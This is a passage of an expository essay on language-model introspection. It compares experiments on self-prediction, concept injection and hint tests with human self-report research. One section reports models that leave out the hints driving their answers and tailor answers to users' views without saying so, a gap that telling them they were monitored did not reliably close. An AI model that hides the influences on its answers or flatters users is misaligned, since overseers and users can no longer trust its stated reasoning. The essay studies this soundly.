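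The method is also better at telling groups of models apart than at judging a single model, because some models that reported accurately had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but don't come from the process they describe. The man who blames hunger whenever he snaps at someone does the same when he happens to be right.

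### Comparing models with outsiders

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders to language models. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter of the word it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of facts about Llama's behaviour.

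On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also more accurate about itself (49.4%) than Llama was about it (36.6%). Even with more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o didn't predict it as accurately as Llama did.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's reports change when its behaviour does, which matters for the argument from original context. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, they trained it further on another model's answers, without asking it anything about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its reports had therefore changed at least partly to match, which should not have happened if it had only stored a description of its old behaviour.

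Binder and colleagues think the model may work out its answer internally and then read off the second letter. This would explain why models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. It would also be a limited kind of self-knowledge. The driver might correctly predict that she would turn left by imagining the drive, without knowing what would make her turn.

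Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared on a task much closer to naming a cue. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a prompt such as "Are you sure?" would make them change an answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

GPT-4o may also be the wrong outsider to compare with Llama, because the two models are so different. A woman's twin might predict her better than a stranger could, without any access to her mind. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They measured the probability each model gave to the sentences in pairs where one was grammatical and the other was not. They also asked the models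 which sentence was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a near-twin's. The result was the same when models had to choose which of two words should come next in a text.

These findings don't contradict Binder's, since Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models to predict themselves. But the findings leave open whether a model nearly identical to Llama, trained on the same facts, would have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

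A model can also seem to introspect when it is only using its own output as evidence. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, on which a model introspects if it accurately reports an internal state that helped to cause the report. A model could meet this definition by noticing that it had written a strange sentence and inferring that its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a patient who reads a thermometer to find out whether he has a fever would then be introspecting too. They require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

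In one study, four models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) and then said whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when the instruction was to write a crazy sentence and "low" when it was to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. Their mistake resembles the stimulus error, because they answered a question about an internal state by describing the sentence they had just written.

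### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues think that introspection requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a state that represents something about another state, for instance that the model produced an answer by guessing. The second condition is needed because everything a model does depends on its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal states, but nobody would say it is reporting on them.

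By this standard, a model that predicts its answer by working it out internally has privileged access but may not be introspecting. Singh and colleagues also found that some experiments failed to show even privileged access. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict the groups at least as well from the words alone. When they replaced the groups with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than chance.

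They then turned to experiments in which researchers inject a concept, such as bread, into a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects anything. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic had reported that its Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had appeared to detect injections often reported an injection on these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may have been responding to anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect that something is abnormal without being able to identify the concept.

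In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while a Qwen model processed the start of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected one. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, barely higher than the 0.2% without an injection. When they first gave the model a text explaining how a model might detect injections, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The model's internal activity also often showed which of nine concepts they had injected. In the best version of the experiment, this worked nearly every time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

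So the model's first denials were a poor guide to what its internal activity could reveal, which supports Newell and Shanks's demand for sensitive questions. But the explanatory text that helped this model reduced the accuracy of a larger Llama model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim to have found second-order monitoring.

### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers test whether models leave out influences, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If a model answers C without the hint but A when the hint points to A, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Comparing a model's answers with and without the hint largely avoids Smith and Miller's objection that nobody could tell which shoppers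 in the stocking study had been influenced.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a test in which the hint was a black square beside one of the answers. Three models trained to reason at length mentioned the square between 17% and 35% of the time, while the highest rate among the other models was 3%.

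In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would greatly underestimate how often the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning. The rates also depend on the classification method, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

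A model can mention a hint without saying that it acted on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues measured whether models report acting on hints. They gave 15 models questions on contested subjects, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with evidence of the user's outlook. When an answer agreed with that outlook, they checked the model's reasoning for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user.

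All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the user's outlook from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. They also recorded one less often when the same text came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. This second gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. Some answers may have agreed with the user by chance, though Gema and colleagues left out cases in which the model took a firm position without the evidence.

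The difference between summaries and emails fits the idea that agents leave out influences that are harder to name. A model can repeat "the user is conservative" from a summary, but it has to put that into words itself if the evidence is spread over a dozen emails. Still, a model that doesn't mention an influence might be able to report it if asked. Plunkett and colleagues distinguish their own test, which measures what models *can* report, from hint tests, which usually measure what models mention unprompted.

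### Identifying a state without explaining it

Researchers can also try to translate a model's internal activity into English without relying on what the model says about itself. One method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two networks. The first describes an internal state in a few phrases, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

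Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test by identifying a state, even if it is wrong about what the state does. Suppose the first network writes that a state responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is using it to soften bad news. The second network may be able to reconstruct the state from the part about "sorry" alone, so the part about bad news could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

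Changing a model's internal representation is a better test of what that representation does. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin". They suspected that it had reached this answer through an internal representation of Texas, so they replaced that representation with one related to California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

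Similarly, the coffee drinker's colleague could confirm that she is tired without learning whether that is why she goes to the kitchen.

### What carries over from people

The argument from original context applies only partly to language models. A model's training is something like an original context, and its reports can fail to reflect changes in its choices. The Qwen model that chose well but reported badly may still have been reporting the weights it would have reported before training, which could be checked by comparing its reports with the untrained model's. But Binder's retrained GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour more often than its old. More importantly, these experiments train a model to make certain choices for Macbeth, without giving it a purpose and then taking it away. Such training doesn't show that the model ever pursued an end of its own.

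Nisbett and Wilson's challenge applies more fully to language models. A model trained on human writing has learned many common beliefs about why people do things, so it can give a plausible explanation of almost any choice. Researchers therefore need random preferences or a well-matched outsider to show that a report draws on more than those beliefs.

An accurate report of a weight does not by itself show that a model is conscious. Plunkett and colleagues use "introspection" to mean giving accurate information that comes from access to one's own internal operations, not conscious awareness. A very short program could store Macbeth's five weights in a table, use the table to choose a condo, and print the weights on request. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, but nobody would think it had experiences. An inaccurate report doesn't show that consciousness is missing either, since the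 stockbrokers who misjudged their own weights were conscious.

Binder and colleagues speculate that an introspective model's reports might one day reveal whether it has feelings. But while researchers can check the weight a model reports giving a factor against thousands of its choices, they have no comparable record of feelings. Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will take fluent descriptions of a model's "thoughts" as evidence of a mind. The network that writes those descriptions learned its vocabulary from training and is rewarded for reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true.
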